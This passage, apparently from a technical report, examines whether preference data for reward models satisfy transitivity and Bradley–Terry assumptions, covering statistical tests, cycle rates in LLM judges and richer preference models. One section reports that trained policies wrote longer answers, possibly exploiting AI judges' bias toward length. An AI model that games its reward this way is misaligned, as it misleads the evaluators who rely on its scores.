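Suppose each pair gets 20 votes, and A beats B in 14, B beats C in 14 and A beats C in 17. The estimated probabilities that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A are then 0.7, 0.7 and 0.15. Raising 0.15 to 1/2 gives a value of 10.8, while lowering both 0.7s to 1/2 gives 3.3 each, or 6.6 in total. The test statistic is the smaller value, 6.6, which is above the threshold, so the test confirms weak transitivity. If A beats C in only 11 votes, the probability that C beats A is 0.45, and raising it to 1/2 gives a statistic of only 0.2, which is too small to confirm weak transitivity. Confirming it at those proportions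 would take more than 420 votes per pair. Toyoda's simulations used at least 100 votes per pair, so the threshold is only approximate at 20.

For a larger set of responses, the statistic is the smallest value over all triples, so one close triple is enough to prevent confirmation. Because a preference dataset with hundreds of prompts will always contain close triples, reporting the share of triples that pass individually is more useful.

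### The dispute over what a failure means

Psychologists have argued for decades about whether people's preferences are really intransitive. This matters here because data can fail the same test when a group is divided, when preferences change or when people answer carelessly, and these causes require different changes to the data.

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, argue that weak transitivity is the wrong test. They imagine a student who repeatedly offers an adviser two of three meeting places. In 30 offers of each pair, the adviser picks the alumni centre over the library 20 times, the library over the coffee shop 20 times, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre 20 times. This happens because the adviser teaches in a different building on each of three days and always picks the closer place. The ranking is consistent on any one day, and the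 cycle appears only when the student combines the choices from all three days.

No mixture of consistent rankings can explain a second adviser's choices, which follow the pattern 0.9, 0.9, 0.7. Regenwetter and colleagues propose testing the triangle inequality, since every such mixture satisfies it.

The best-known evidence for intransitive preferences is an experiment that Amos Tversky published in 1969. Eight people, selected from 18 because they seemed prone to cycles, chose between five gambles, with 20 choices for each pair. A reanalysis found that six of the eight had choice rates outside the limits set by the triangle inequality, but only one by a statistically significant amount. Among 107 datasets that pooled choices across people, 12 were outside the limits and four significantly so, which is about what chance would produce. In a new experiment with 18 unselected people and three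 sets of gambles, only two of the 54 results were significant, and both came from the same person.

The usual chi-square distribution doesn't give correct p-values for these tests, because the conditions are inequalities and any data that satisfy them fit perfectly. Regenwetter and colleagues instead use a weighted mixture of chi-square distributions. When a single inequality is violated, the mixture puts half its weight on zero and half on a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom, which amounts to a one-sided test.

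The number of violations is a poor measure of their importance. One of Tversky's participants violated six triangle inequalities, but the violations were so small that the p-value was 0.34, higher than the 0.20 for a participant who violated only one. The count also depends on which pair is reversed. If an annotator ranks four responses A, B, C, D but reverses one pair, reversing A and C creates one cyclic triple, while reversing A and D creates two.

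Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, agrees that weak transitivity can mislead and that the evidence that some people have intransitive preferences was weak, but argues that the triangle inequality can mislead too. Suppose one person judges all three pairs in each of 100 sessions. In 66 sessions the person chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, and in the other 34 the person makes the opposite choices. Every session is intransitive, yet the rates of choosing A over B, B over C, and A over C are 0.66, 0.66 and 0.34, which satisfy the triangle inequality and are almost the same as Condorcet's.

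A person with consistent preferences can also fail the triangle inequality. Birnbaum gives the example of someone who always ranks A, B, C in that order but makes mistakes on 10% of choices between A and B, 10% between B and C, and 30% between A and C. The resulting rates are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.7, the same as the second adviser's. This could happen with responses to a prompt if A and C are long and hard to compare while B is short.

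Choice rates alone cannot separate these cases, so Birnbaum recommends keeping each person's full set of answers and repeating every choice within a session. If a person's preference is stable and each answer has probability e of being an error, two answers to the same question disagree with probability 2e(1 − e). Disagreement on 18% of repeats therefore implies an error rate of 10%.

Error rates probably vary between pairs of language-model responses too. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* left "slightly better" judgments out of its model tests because people were too inconsistent when they repeated those comparisons.

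Repeated comparisons are most informative when they cover whole triples. Suppose an annotator has a fixed ranking and errs on 20% of answers. One pass over the three pairs in a triple produces a cycle 16% of the time, but both of two passes produce the same cycle only 1.7% of the time. If an audit finds the same cycle twice in far more than 1.7% of repeated triples, a fixed ranking with a 20% error rate explains the data poorly.

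The significance tests of Regenwetter and colleagues also assume that a person's answers are independent and that their preferences stay the same throughout the experiment. Birnbaum checked these assumptions in Regenwetter and colleagues' data by measuring how often a person's choices agreed between repetitions. For 15 of the 18 people, agreement fell as the repetitions got further apart, which would be very unlikely if both assumptions held. Twenty votes from one person can therefore hold less information than 20 independent votes, and p-values that treat them as independent can be wrong.

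Later evidence is less favourable to transitivity. Birnbaum had 22 people make each choice 60 times over 30 sessions, using gambles that had produced cycles in earlier work. Seven showed significant evidence of intransitive preferences at least part of the time, and 14 showed evidence of changing their preferences during the study. The evidence is therefore mixed, and none of it comes from people comparing texts. For preference data, it is sensible to report weak transitivity, the triangle inequality and a check on independence together.

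### Using response times

Response times can also help separate real cycles from mistakes. *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2023) starts from two well-established findings: when one option is clearly better, people choose it more consistently and answer faster. If errors favour one side, a person might choose the worse option more than half the time, so choice rates can be misleading. Response times help detect this because they give separate information about the strength of each preference.

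Their method combines choice rates with the full distribution of response times. For some pairs, but not all, this establishes which option the person prefers, whatever form the errors take. A cycle counts as genuine only if the method establishes every preference in it. In two existing datasets of choices between gambles, 19% and 14% of the loops for which it could establish every preference were genuine cycles. In many of these cycles, people repeatedly gave up a little money for a slightly better chance of winning, then accepted a much worse chance for a much larger prize, which returned them to the gamble they started with.

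A developer who records decision times during an audit could try the same analysis, but those times also depend on how long the responses take to read. Two long responses take longer to compare than two short ones even when the choice is easy. The developer would at least have to compare times within the same pair, which requires many votes on that pair. Nobody seems to have validated the method on comparisons of long texts.

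### Inconsistency inside one language model

When a single AI model labels the data, differences between annotators can't explain a cycle. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested whether a single model's choices fit one noisy ranking in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. They gave seven open-weight models four tasks: choosing the funnier of two jokes, which of two people a runaway car should hit, the larger of two US cities, and the isotope with the longer half-life. Each task had 50 items, and each model compared all 1,225 pairs repeatedly.

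The researchers measured how far the choices departed from strong transitivity. They ordered the items by average win rate and took every triple A, B, C in that order. The deficit of a triple is the amount by which p(A,C) falls short of the larger of p(A,B) and p(B,C), or zero if it doesn't fall short. For example, if p(A,B) and p(B,C) are both 0.7 and p(A,C) is 0.55, the deficit is 0.15. The test statistic is the average deficit over all triples.

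To estimate how large this average would be by chance, they assumed that the probability of choosing one item over another never falls as the gap between their average win rates grows. They fitted the best such curve to the data without choosing a formula for it, simulated 1,000 datasets from it and computed the deficit in each. This null hypothesis is more general than Bradley–Terry because it allows any increasing link. However, the average win rate is only a stand-in for the hidden score, and their argument for using it works best when the scores are close together.

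Nearly all the model and task combinations had a larger deficit than chance would explain. Mixing orders and wordings could have caused this, so Chawla and colleagues repeated the analysis separately for each of the eight combinations of four instruction wordings and two presentation orders. They also labeled the options with random letters. The deficit still exceeded chance at the 5% significance level in every condition, so mixing orders and wordings cannot fully explain it.

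The median excess over the eight conditions ranged from 0.0002 for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations to 0.092 for OLMo 3 7B on the car dilemmas. An excess of 0.0002 is detectable only because there are so many comparisons, and it would make no practical difference to a reward model. At 0.092, probabilities fall short by an average of nine percentage points more than expected from noise.

Chawla and colleagues write that every random utility model satisfies strong transitivity, and conclude that no single ranking can explain the results. The first claim is true only if the noise is independent and identically distributed for all items on one scale. Random utility models in the usual sense allow any joint distribution of utilities, including that of Condorcet's three groups, which violates even weak transitivity.

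Strong transitivity can fail even when all responses are scored on a single scale, if some scores are noisier than others. Suppose responses A, B and C have average scores of 2, 1 and 0, with Gaussian noise that has a standard deviation of 0.5 for A and B but 3 for C, because opinions about C vary widely. Then A beats B 92% of the time, B beats C 63% of the time, and A beats C 74% of the time. Strong transitivity fails because 74% is less than 92%, although the average scores give the right ranking. A failure can therefore mean that some responses are more controversial than others. Bradley–Terry is still wrong in that case, but its scores may rank the responses correctly.

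The researchers' explanation is that each model contains several rankings and uses one of them for each choice. They fitted a mixture of up to five Bradley–Terry models, each with some random guessing, and measured the effective number of rankings. This number is 1 if one ranking has all the weight and 2 if two share it equally. It ranged from 1.0 to 4.9 across models and tasks. The mixture predicted held-out pairs at least as well as a single Bradley–Terry model in most cases, with the largest gains on the car dilemmas and half-lives.

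Some of the excess deficits must come from something other than a mixture of Bradley–Terry rankings, such as unequal noise. On the car dilemmas, Gemma 4 31B had an effective number of rankings of 1.0, yet its excess deficit was 0.033 and significant in every condition. On half-lives, OLMo 3 7B also had a single ranking, and its excess was 0.077.

Separate rankings can also come from confusion about facts rather than from separate values. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver, the 19th largest US city, third in two of its rankings and 41st in the main one. If an AI annotator's cycles come from such confusion, a better annotator would be more useful than a reward model that represents several points of view.

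Chawla and colleagues also fitted the mixture to human answers to the car dilemmas, pooled across people. The main ranking, with 59% of the weight, protected children and pregnant women. A second, with 26%, did roughly the opposite and protected doctors, executives and people who obeyed the law. A third had the remaining 15%, making the effective number of rankings 2.6. The researchers did not report the strong-transitivity test for these answers, so the fit shows that people disagree but not how badly a single score would represent them.

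### Cycle rates in AI judges

Several research groups have counted cycles in language models' judgments of responses. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3 models choose directly between UltraFeedback responses. The dataset's standard preference pairs come from ratings, so they can't cycle. The smaller model's choices were intransitive in 10.8% of samples and the larger model's in 7.6%. The researchers also list HelpSteer2 as a dataset they tested but give no rate for it. HelpSteer2 normally has only two responses per prompt, which is too few for a cycle.

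*LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports rates for three judges of long answers to questions, and *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reports one for GPT-4o on the Nectar dataset.

| Source | Responses judged | Judge | Intransitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tripathi and colleagues | UltraFeedback | Llama 3 8B | 10.8% |
| Tripathi and colleagues | UltraFeedback | Llama 3 70B | 7.6% |
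| *LFQA-HP-1M* | Long answers to questions | GPT-4o | 4.7% |
| *LFQA-HP-1M* | Long answers to questions | Llama 4 | 12.2% |
| *LFQA-HP-1M* | Long answers to questions | Gemini 2.5 | 15.3% |
| *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* | Nectar | GPT-4o, averaging over its possible ratings | 2.0% |

The rates are not directly comparable. *LFQA-HP-1M* leaves out triples in which the judge prefers B to both A and C, because these can't form a cycle. A judge that chose at random would produce cycles in at least a third of the remaining triples, compared with a quarter of all triples.

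*Back to Blackwell* (2026) instead counts the prompts with at least one cycle among N responses, which makes cycles look far more common as N grows. Four responses contain four triples, but ten contain 120. If each triple had an independent 5% chance of a cycle, 19% of prompts with four responses would have at least one, as would nearly all prompts with ten. The researchers also had the judge assess each item on a checklist separately, which reduced the cycles but didn't eliminate them.

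None of these rates alone shows that Bradley–Terry is wrong. If a judge has a fixed ranking but gives the opposite answer 5% of the time, 4.8% of its triples will cycle. The first check is whether the judge repeats its answers. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* requires at least 95% of a model's answers on a pair to match its most common answer. If a judge gives the same cyclic answers every time, the cycle reflects its preferences, and no set of scores can reproduce its labels.

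Stronger judges are usually more consistent. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found more intransitivity with GPT-3.5-Turbo than with GPT-4-Turbo. It also found that GPT-4-Turbo generally became less consistent as the models it compared got closer in quality. Noise would also produce this decline, since close comparisons are nearly coin flips. But a more accurate judge can be less consistent. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, judges that reasoned step by step before ranking pairs were more accurate but also more intransitive. All these judges are older than the best current models, so a developer should measure the consistency of the judge that labelled the data.

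### The shortage of human tests

Few tests use human comparisons of language-model responses. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* notes the lack of a curated dataset of intransitive human preferences. The closest test is Xing's analysis of Chatbot Arena votes, but it pools votes over prompts, which can itself create cycles.

Developers nevertheless make confident claims both for and against transitivity. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a family of reward models, calls human preferences "often intransitive" and treats Bradley–Terry as a smooth approximation to them, but its discussion of the problem gives no cycle rate. Its developers also correct or give less weight to labels that create cycles and contradict a trusted reward model. That may improve training, but it removes evidence a transitivity test needs, so the test has to use the original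 votes.

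## Testing whether one score per response fits, and what is learned when it does not

Transitivity and the triangle inequality only set limits on the third probability in a triple, so preferences can satisfy both and still be far from Bradley–Terry. Bradley–Terry requires that probability to have one exact value, given the other two, which we can test directly. We can also test whether another link function fits better, and whether a model that allows cycles predicts held-out votes better. If Bradley–Terry fails these tests, the trained scores depend partly on which pairs the annotators compared.

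### The exact condition on a cycle

Under Bradley–Terry, the log-odds around any loop sum to zero, so the odds of A over B, B over C and C over A multiply to 1. Rearranging gives

p(A,B) × p(B,C) × p(C,A) = p(B,A) × p(C,B) × p(A,C)

The left side is the chance that single votes on the three pairs form the cycle A over B, B over C, C over A, and the right side is the chance of the opposite cycle, so the two directions are equally likely under Bradley–Terry.

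In the earlier triple, where p(A,B) and p(B,C) are 0.7 and p(A,C) is 0.55, the cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A has a probability of 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.45, or 22%. The reverse cycle has a probability of 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.55, or 5%. The log-odds around the first cycle sum to 0.847 + 0.847 − 0.201 = 1.49, but under Bradley–Terry they would sum to zero.

To get the standard error of the sum, we add the reciprocals of the six vote counts, one for each side of each pair, and take the square root. With 100 votes per pair, the counts are 70, 30, 70, 30, 55 and 45, and the standard error is 0.37.

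| Votes per pair | Standard error | Sum ÷ standard error | Chance of rejecting Bradley–Terry at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.16 | 1.3 | 25% |
| 25 | 0.74 | 2.0 | 53% |
| 50 | 0.52 | 2.9 | 82% |
| 100 | 0.37 | 4.1 | 98% |

Detecting this departure with 80% probability takes about 48 votes per pair. Showing that the same triple violates strong transitivity takes roughly twice as many, because 0.55 is closer to the 0.7 threshold for strong transitivity than to the 0.845 that Bradley–Terry requires.

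If all the votes on a pair agree, its log-odds are infinite. This happens with 12% of pairs if the true probability is 90% and each pair has 20 votes. The usual remedy is to add half a vote to each side of every pair. Dropping the unanimous pairs would be worse because it would remove the most one-sided comparisons from the test.

### Pooling many triples

A departure from Bradley–Terry can be too small to detect in any one triple and still be clear across a dataset. Suppose A beats B and B beats C 70% of the time, but A beats C 77% of the time instead of the 84.5% the model predicts. This triple satisfies strong transitivity. Its log-odds around the cycle (A over B, B over C, C over A) sum to 0.49 instead of zero, a difference that would take about 500 votes per pair to detect.

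Suppose an audit contains 200 such triples from different prompts, with 20 votes per pair. Divide each triple's sum by its standard error, square the result, and add up the 200 squares. If Bradley–Terry holds, the total averages about 200 and exceeds 234 only 5% of the time. In this audit, it would average about 262 and exceed 234 nearly 90% of the time.

Squaring discards the sign of each sum, but the sign can help explain why the model doesn't fit. If we label the responses A, B and C from best to worst, a positive sum means that A beats C less often than Bradley–Terry predicts, and a negative sum means that A beats C more often. Careless annotators produce a positive sum, which is 0.50 in the earlier example where 30% of labels were flipped. The two groups of annotators with different reward functions produce a sum of −0.40. To use the signs, a developer should rank the responses with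 half the votes and compute the sums from the other half. Otherwise the same noise affects both the ranking and the sum.

The likelihood-ratio test extends this to any pattern of comparisons. Fit one score per response, and for each pair let p be the observed share of votes and q the share that the fitted scores predict. The statistic is

G = 2 × the sum over pairs of votes × [p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))]

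If Bradley–Terry holds, G follows a chi-square distribution whose degrees of freedom equal the number of constraints. For the triple with 0.7, 0.7 and 0.55, the best-fitting scores predict 0.585, 0.585 and 0.665. The 5% threshold for one constraint is 3.84. G is below it with 10 votes per pair (1.7) and above it with 25 (4.3) and 100 (17.0). An audit with 300 prompts and four responses each has 900 constraints and a threshold of about 971.

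The chi-square distribution is only approximate when pairs have few votes, so taking the threshold from simulated votes is safer, as in the transitivity tests. The test also assumes that votes are independent. If the same people judge every pair for a prompt, a developer can check the result by resampling annotators instead of individual votes.

With enough votes, a test based on G will reject Bradley–Terry even for departures too small to matter. A useful measure of a departure's size is the misfit per vote, which is G minus the number of constraints, divided by twice the number of votes. If the 900-constraint audit has 36,000 votes and G is 1,100, the test rejects the model decisively, but the misfit is only 0.003 per vote. The triple with 0.7, 0.7 and 0.55 has a misfit of 0.028 per vote, ten times as much. Both figures are on the same scale as the training loss, which is 0.69 for a model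 that guesses 50% every time.

### Wrong link or no score

Chi-square tests of this kind have existed for decades, but they rely on large-sample approximations. Makur and Singh (2024), in *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model*, ask how large a departure from the model must be before any test can reliably detect it. If annotators compare every pair among n items k times, the smallest detectable departure shrinks in proportion to 1/√(nk), so collecting four times as many votes per pair halves it.

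*Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models* (Makur and Singh, 2025) extends the test to other link functions. The user chooses a link, fits the scores with half the votes on each pair, and uses the other half to estimate the squared gap between the true preference probability and the fitted one, subtracting the amount expected from noise alone. Suppose 7 of 10 held-back votes prefer A and the fitted probability is 0.585. The squared gap between 0.7 and 0.585 is 0.013, but noise in ten votes is expected to add about 0.023, so the estimate is −0.010. One pair is uninformative, so the test adds up the estimates over all pairs. It rejects the link if the total exceeds the 95th percentile of totals from votes simulated with that link and random scores.

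The 2025 guarantee is less useful for preference data than for tournaments. Annotators never compare responses to different prompts, so each new prompt adds responses but only a few pairs. Restated as an average gap per compared pair, the guarantee improves with the number of votes per pair but not with the number of prompts. A pooled likelihood-ratio test benefits from more prompts.

Each run of the 2025 test checks one link. If the logistic link fails and another passes, the link is probably the problem. If every plausible link fails, it is more likely that no single score exists. Makur and Singh ran the test with logistic and Gaussian links on votes from Chatbot Arena, treating language models as the items. About 10% of random splits of the votes exceeded the threshold for small groups of the most frequently compared models, and about 60% did for the top 21 models. Since both links fitted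 well for small groups and badly for large ones, the choice between them does not seem to be the main problem.

That doesn't establish that a single score per response can't describe people's preferences, for three reasons. The votes are pooled over prompts, and pooling alone can make them violate Bradley–Terry. Larger groups also contain more pairs, so the test may have become more sensitive. And Makur and Singh kept the order in which voters saw the two answers, so a habit of favouring the first answer would also count as misfit.

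Comparing logistic and Gaussian links is not very informative because their predictions are so similar. A developer with many triples can instead check all increasing links at once, because under any fixed link, p(A,B) and p(B,C) determine p(A,C). The developer can take all the triples in which p(A,B) and p(B,C) are both about 0.7 and look at p(A,C). If it is about 0.845 throughout, the logistic link fits. If it is about 0.77 throughout, one score per response may still fit, but with a different link. If it varies from 0.55 to 0.95 by more than sampling noise would explain, no common link can account for the data. The check still works when annotators are noisier on some prompts, if the noise only shrinks all the score gaps for a given prompt by the same factor.

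### Comparing Bradley–Terry with a richer model

The tests so far check whether Bradley–Terry is exactly right. A developer may care more about whether another model would predict preferences better. The developer can test this by fitting both models to the same votes and comparing the probabilities they assign to votes not used for fitting. The usual measure is the held-out loss, which is the loss function used in training, averaged over those held-out votes.

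Bradley–Terry's failure can look much larger when the developer holds out whole pairs than when they hold out random votes. Suppose A beats B and B beats C 70% of the time, A beats C 55% of the time, and the model is trained only on votes from the first two pairs. It then predicts that A beats C 84.5% of the time, and its average log loss on that pair is 0.93. Predicting either 50% or the true 55% would give a loss of about 0.69. If the developer instead held out random votes from all three pairs, the training data would include votes on A against C, the fitted scores would be a compromise among the three pairs, and the failure would look much smaller.

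The richer model can be a mixture of several Bradley–Terry rankings, like the one Chawla and colleagues fitted to language models' choices, or it can represent cycles directly. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* takes the second approach with a "general preference model", a network that gives each response a short list of numbers (a vector) instead of a single score. In two dimensions, each vector can be drawn as an arrow from the centre of a circle, and the log-odds between two responses depend on the angle from one arrow to the other. Three evenly spaced arrows form a cycle in which each response beats the next. The network still processes each response only once, whereas a model that processes both responses together needs a separate pass for every pair.

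Two dimensions cannot represent every mixture of cycles and rankings. For one response to beat three others, their arrows must all lie within the half-circle on one side of it, but three responses that form a cycle have to spread around the whole circle. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, therefore add an ordinary score to the vector:

log-odds(A,B) = r(A) − r(B) + cyclic part(A,B)

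In their underlying theory, a response's score is its average log-odds against all responses, including itself, and the cyclic part is what remains of the log-odds after subtracting the score differences. For the triple with 0.7, 0.7 and 0.55, A's score is (0 + 0.847 + 0.201) / 3 = 0.35, B's is 0 and C's is −0.35. The difference between A's and B's scores accounts for 0.35 of the 0.847 log-odds between them, which leaves 0.50. The other two steps around the cycle leave 0.50 each. The three remainders add up to 1.49, which is the sum that must be zero under the cycle condition.

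### What the richer models gained in prediction

Richer models do much better than Bradley–Terry on artificial cycles. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* built cycles from UltraFeedback by changing the criterion between comparisons, for example choosing A over B for honesty and B over C for helpfulness. The general preference model predicted every choice correctly, while Bradley–Terry reward models got 50% to 63% right. A model that gives each response a single score can get at most two of the three choices in a cycle right, so the Bradley–Terry models could not have exceeded 67%. The result shows that the general preference model can represent cycles, but not that ordinary preference data contain many.

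Both groups of researchers also trained their models on about 80,000 ordinary preference pairs. They tested the models on RewardBench, which checks whether a model picks the better of two responses, or on its successor, RewardBench 2, where most questions require picking the correct response from four. The table gives the best result for each type of model.

| Benchmark and size of network | Bradley–Terry | General preference model | Score plus cyclic part |
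|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, 2 billion parameters (*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*) | 74.85% | 82.29% | Not tested |
| RewardBench, 8 billion (*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*) | 90.56% | 91.90% | Not tested |
| RewardBench 2, 2 billion (Huang and colleagues) | 55.93% | 56.40% | 57.63% |
| RewardBench 2, 8 billion (Huang and colleagues) | 70.10% | 70.08% | 70.95% |

The only large gain is the 7.44 points for the small network on RewardBench. When Huang and colleagues retrained all the models with the same settings, the general preference model barely beat Bradley–Terry with the small network and matched it with the large one. Adding a score to the cyclic part gained 1.23 and 0.85 points over the best alternative.

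These gains must come from the richer models learning something more useful about which responses are good, because the test questions contain no cycles to represent. A single pair can't form a cycle, and when one response out of four is correct, one score per response is enough to rank it first.

Extra capacity is one possible reason, although the added numbers are few compared with the billions of parameters in the network. With the small network in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, accuracy did not rise steadily with the number of dimensions. It was 80.3% with two, 80.4% with four, 82.3% with six and 81.0% with eight. This is evidence against a simple effect of size, but neither group reports the control that would settle the question, a model with the same number of outputs that combines them into a single score and so can't represent cycles.

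The cyclic part can also work as a second score. It contains only cycles if the vectors average to zero over all responses; otherwise, part of it is an ordinary difference between two scores. Huang and colleagues found an average vector of about (0.13, −0.51) in one of their small models, and they acknowledge that the cyclic part may have captured some transitive signal. Some of the improvement may therefore come from having two ways to compute a score.

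The smaller gains are also within the range that minor design choices produce. When Huang and colleagues removed individual components from their model, average accuracy changed by −1.14 to +0.58 points. They also emphasise the questions with several equally correct answers, where the large model scored 74.51% and Bradley–Terry scored 73.53%. All scores in that category are multiples of 1/102, so the difference is a single question.

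Both groups report accuracy, not held-out loss. Accuracy changes only when the model predicts a different winner, so it can miss improvements in the predicted probabilities. A developer who wants to know whether Bradley–Terry is worsening their model's predictions would learn more from held-out loss on an audit sample with loops than from any of these benchmark results.

### What happened to the trained policies

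*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* used both kinds of model to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 policy. In each of three rounds, the policy wrote several responses to each prompt, and training raised the probability of those the preference model favoured. GPT-4 Turbo then judged the policy's answers against its own on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of general instructions.

Two sizes of preference model, two training algorithms and three rounds gave 12 comparisons between the general preference model and Bradley–Terry. The general preference model gave a higher win rate in all 12, by 0.7 to 4.9 points. But its policies also wrote longer answers, averaging 3,249 tokens against 1,969 for Bradley–Terry in the most extreme case, and AI judges tend to favour longer answers. When the win rate was corrected for length, the general preference model had the lower win rate in 10 of the 12 comparisons.

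The researchers suggest that the vectors may capture the value of comprehensive answers, in which case the length correction is unfair to them. The policy may instead have learned to exploit a preference for longer responses. A variant of the training that adjusts for length slightly favours this second explanation. With that variant, the length-corrected win rates were almost identical, at 45.55% and 45.51%, although the general preference model's policy still wrote longer responses.

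Huang and colleagues report larger gains. With the small preference model, their policy won 46.8% of comparisons on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, while a policy trained with Bradley–Terry won 40.9%. But they changed the training algorithm as well as the preference model, so we can't attribute the whole difference to cycles. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the new algorithm accounted for 1.75 points of their length-corrected win rate of 44.75%.

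Results from this algorithm also cast doubt on the importance of cycles. The algorithm changes the weights of the score and the cyclic part from round to round. The recommended setting uses only the score in the first round, then gives the cyclic part a weight of 0.29 in the second and 0.42 in the third. With the large preference model, this setting gave a length-corrected win rate of 41.9%, compared with 40.6% for constant weights of 1 on both parts and 38.7% for the reverse schedule, which starts with the cyclic part alone. The policies did best when the cyclic part played a small role early on. The differences are only a few points and the judges were again GPT models, so this is weak evidence, but it doesn't suggest that ignoring cycles makes Bradley–Terry policies much worse.

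### What training recovers when Bradley–Terry is wrong

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, work out what the Bradley–Terry loss minimizes when no scores fit. The loss equals a constant plus a weighted average, over all pairs, of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true preference probability p and the model's probability q. This divergence is the expression in square brackets in the likelihood-ratio test, and it is zero only if p and q are equal. Each pair is weighted by how often annotators compared it. Minimizing the loss therefore means finding the Bradley–Terry model with the smallest weighted average divergence, and which model that is can depend on how often each pair was compared.

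If Bradley–Terry holds, the weights don't affect the answer, because the correct scores make every divergence zero. If it doesn't hold, they can change which response comes first. Suppose people prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 55% of the time and B to C 90% of the time. Majorities prefer A to both of the others, so weak transitivity holds and A seems the natural winner. But with equal numbers of comparisons, the fitted model ranks B first:

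| Pair | True preference probability | Fitted probability with equal comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| A over C | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| B over C | 0.90 | 0.75 |

The fit has to reproduce each response's total number of wins. B wins 40% of its comparisons with A and 90% with C, an average of 65%, while A averages 57.5%. B's large win over C outweighs its narrow loss to A, so the fit scores B above A.

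Now suppose annotators compare A and B w times as often as each of the other pairs. If A and B have equal scores, the model predicts that each beats the other 50% of the time and that each beats C with the same probability, q. Matching A's wins requires 0.5w + q = 0.6w + 0.55, and matching B's requires 0.5w + q = 0.4w + 0.9. Both equations hold only if w is 1.75. If w is larger, A scores higher than B, and best-of-N sampling from these three responses would return A instead of B, even though nobody's preferences have changed.

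There are reasonable arguments for either A or B as the winner. These probabilities could come from a population in which 50% rank the responses A, B, C, 40% rank them B, C, A, and 5% each rank them A, C, B and C, A, B. A is then the first choice of 55% and the last choice of 40%, while 90% rank B first or second. The problem is that the winner depends on how often each pair is compared, which the developer probably chose for convenience.

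In ordinary preference data with one pair per prompt, no single prompt contains this conflict. It can still arise across prompts, because one network scores all the responses. If A, B and C are kinds of response, such as blunt, balanced and evasive answers, the network's scores for them will be a compromise that depends on how often each kind was compared with the others in the training data.

Pukdee and colleagues also identify a way to produce data that automatically fit Bradley–Terry. Suppose a developer uses no annotators and instead has a strong language model write the "chosen" response and a weak one independently write the "rejected" response. Say the strong model's answers are blunt, balanced and evasive 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, and the weak model's 20%, 30% and 50%. Among pairs with one blunt and one balanced answer, the blunt one is "chosen" with odds of (0.5 × 0.3) / (0.3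 × 0.2), or 2.5. The odds for balanced over evasive are also 2.5, and for blunt over evasive they are 6.25, which equals 2.5 × 2.5, as Bradley–Terry requires.

For any two generators, the score of a response is also the logarithm of how much more likely the good generator is to write it than the bad one. These data pass a Bradley–Terry test by construction, as do preferences derived from ratings. The reward model learns what distinguishes one generator from the other, including irrelevant differences in style.

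The choice of the bad generator also affects how much the reward model learns from a limited dataset. In simulations with 16 items, Pukdee and colleagues kept the true scores fixed and varied how good the rejected responses were. When almost all the rejected responses were very bad or very good, comparisons linked some items only weakly and the learned rankings were poor, though strong links did not guarantee good rankings.

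### Does only the order matter?

Most of this would be unimportant if, as Sun and colleagues argue, a reward model only has to rank responses correctly. They propose using an ordinary classifier instead of Bradley–Terry, and compare the two approaches in more than 12,000 training runs with six language models and two datasets.

Their argument assumes that there is a right order. The last example has two candidates for that order, and changing the method doesn't help to choose between them. A classifier that predicts whether a response won its comparison ranks responses by their share of wins. It also puts B first when all pairs are compared equally often, and switches to A when A–B comparisons become more than 1.75 times as common.

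When responses have a correct order, knowing that order is enough for best-of-N sampling. It would also be enough for reinforcement learning without a drift penalty if training could continue until the policy always gave the best response to every prompt. Real training stops well before that point, so the size of the scores also matters, in two ways.

The first is the drift penalty. Under the usual penalty, the best policy's probability for each response is the starting probability times e^(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1, where r is the response's score and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose β is 1 and the policy starts with three equally likely responses. If their scores are 2, 1 and 0, the best policy gives them 67%, 24% and 9% of the time. If the scores are 2, 1.9 and 0, the order is the same but the percentages become 49%, 44% and 7%.

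Score sizes also matter without a penalty if the policy can't fully control which response it produces. Suppose a cautious style always produces a middling response, and an ambitious style produces the best or the worst response with equal probability. If the worst, middling and best responses score 0, 1 and 1.8, the ambitious style averages 0.9 and the policy learns the cautious style. If the best response scores 3 instead, the ambitious style averages 1.5 and the policy learns that one. The order of the responses is the same in both cases, so a reward model that gets only the order right could teach either style.

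The experiments in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* happen to test whether training depends on more than the order of the scores. The paper's two training algorithms rank the sampled responses identically when they use the same Bradley–Terry reward model, but one uses each response's average probability of winning and the other its average log-odds. After the first round, log-odds gave the higher length-corrected win rate, at 34.0% against 32.0% with the small reward model and 36.3% against 32.2% with the large one. By the third round with the large reward model, probabilities gave the higher rate, at 42.6% against 40.4%. Part of the difference may come from the size of the training steps, but that also depends on the scale of the scores, which a correct order does not determine.

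## Checking the calibration of predicted preference probabilities

Reinforcement learning depends on the size of reward differences as well as their order, so the preference probabilities implied by those differences should be accurate. If a reward model gives one response a 70% chance of being preferred in each of 1,000 pairs, annotators should choose the favored response in about 700 of them. A calibration check compares such predictions with votes the reward model was not trained on. The check works even on datasets without loops of comparisons.

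### The procedure

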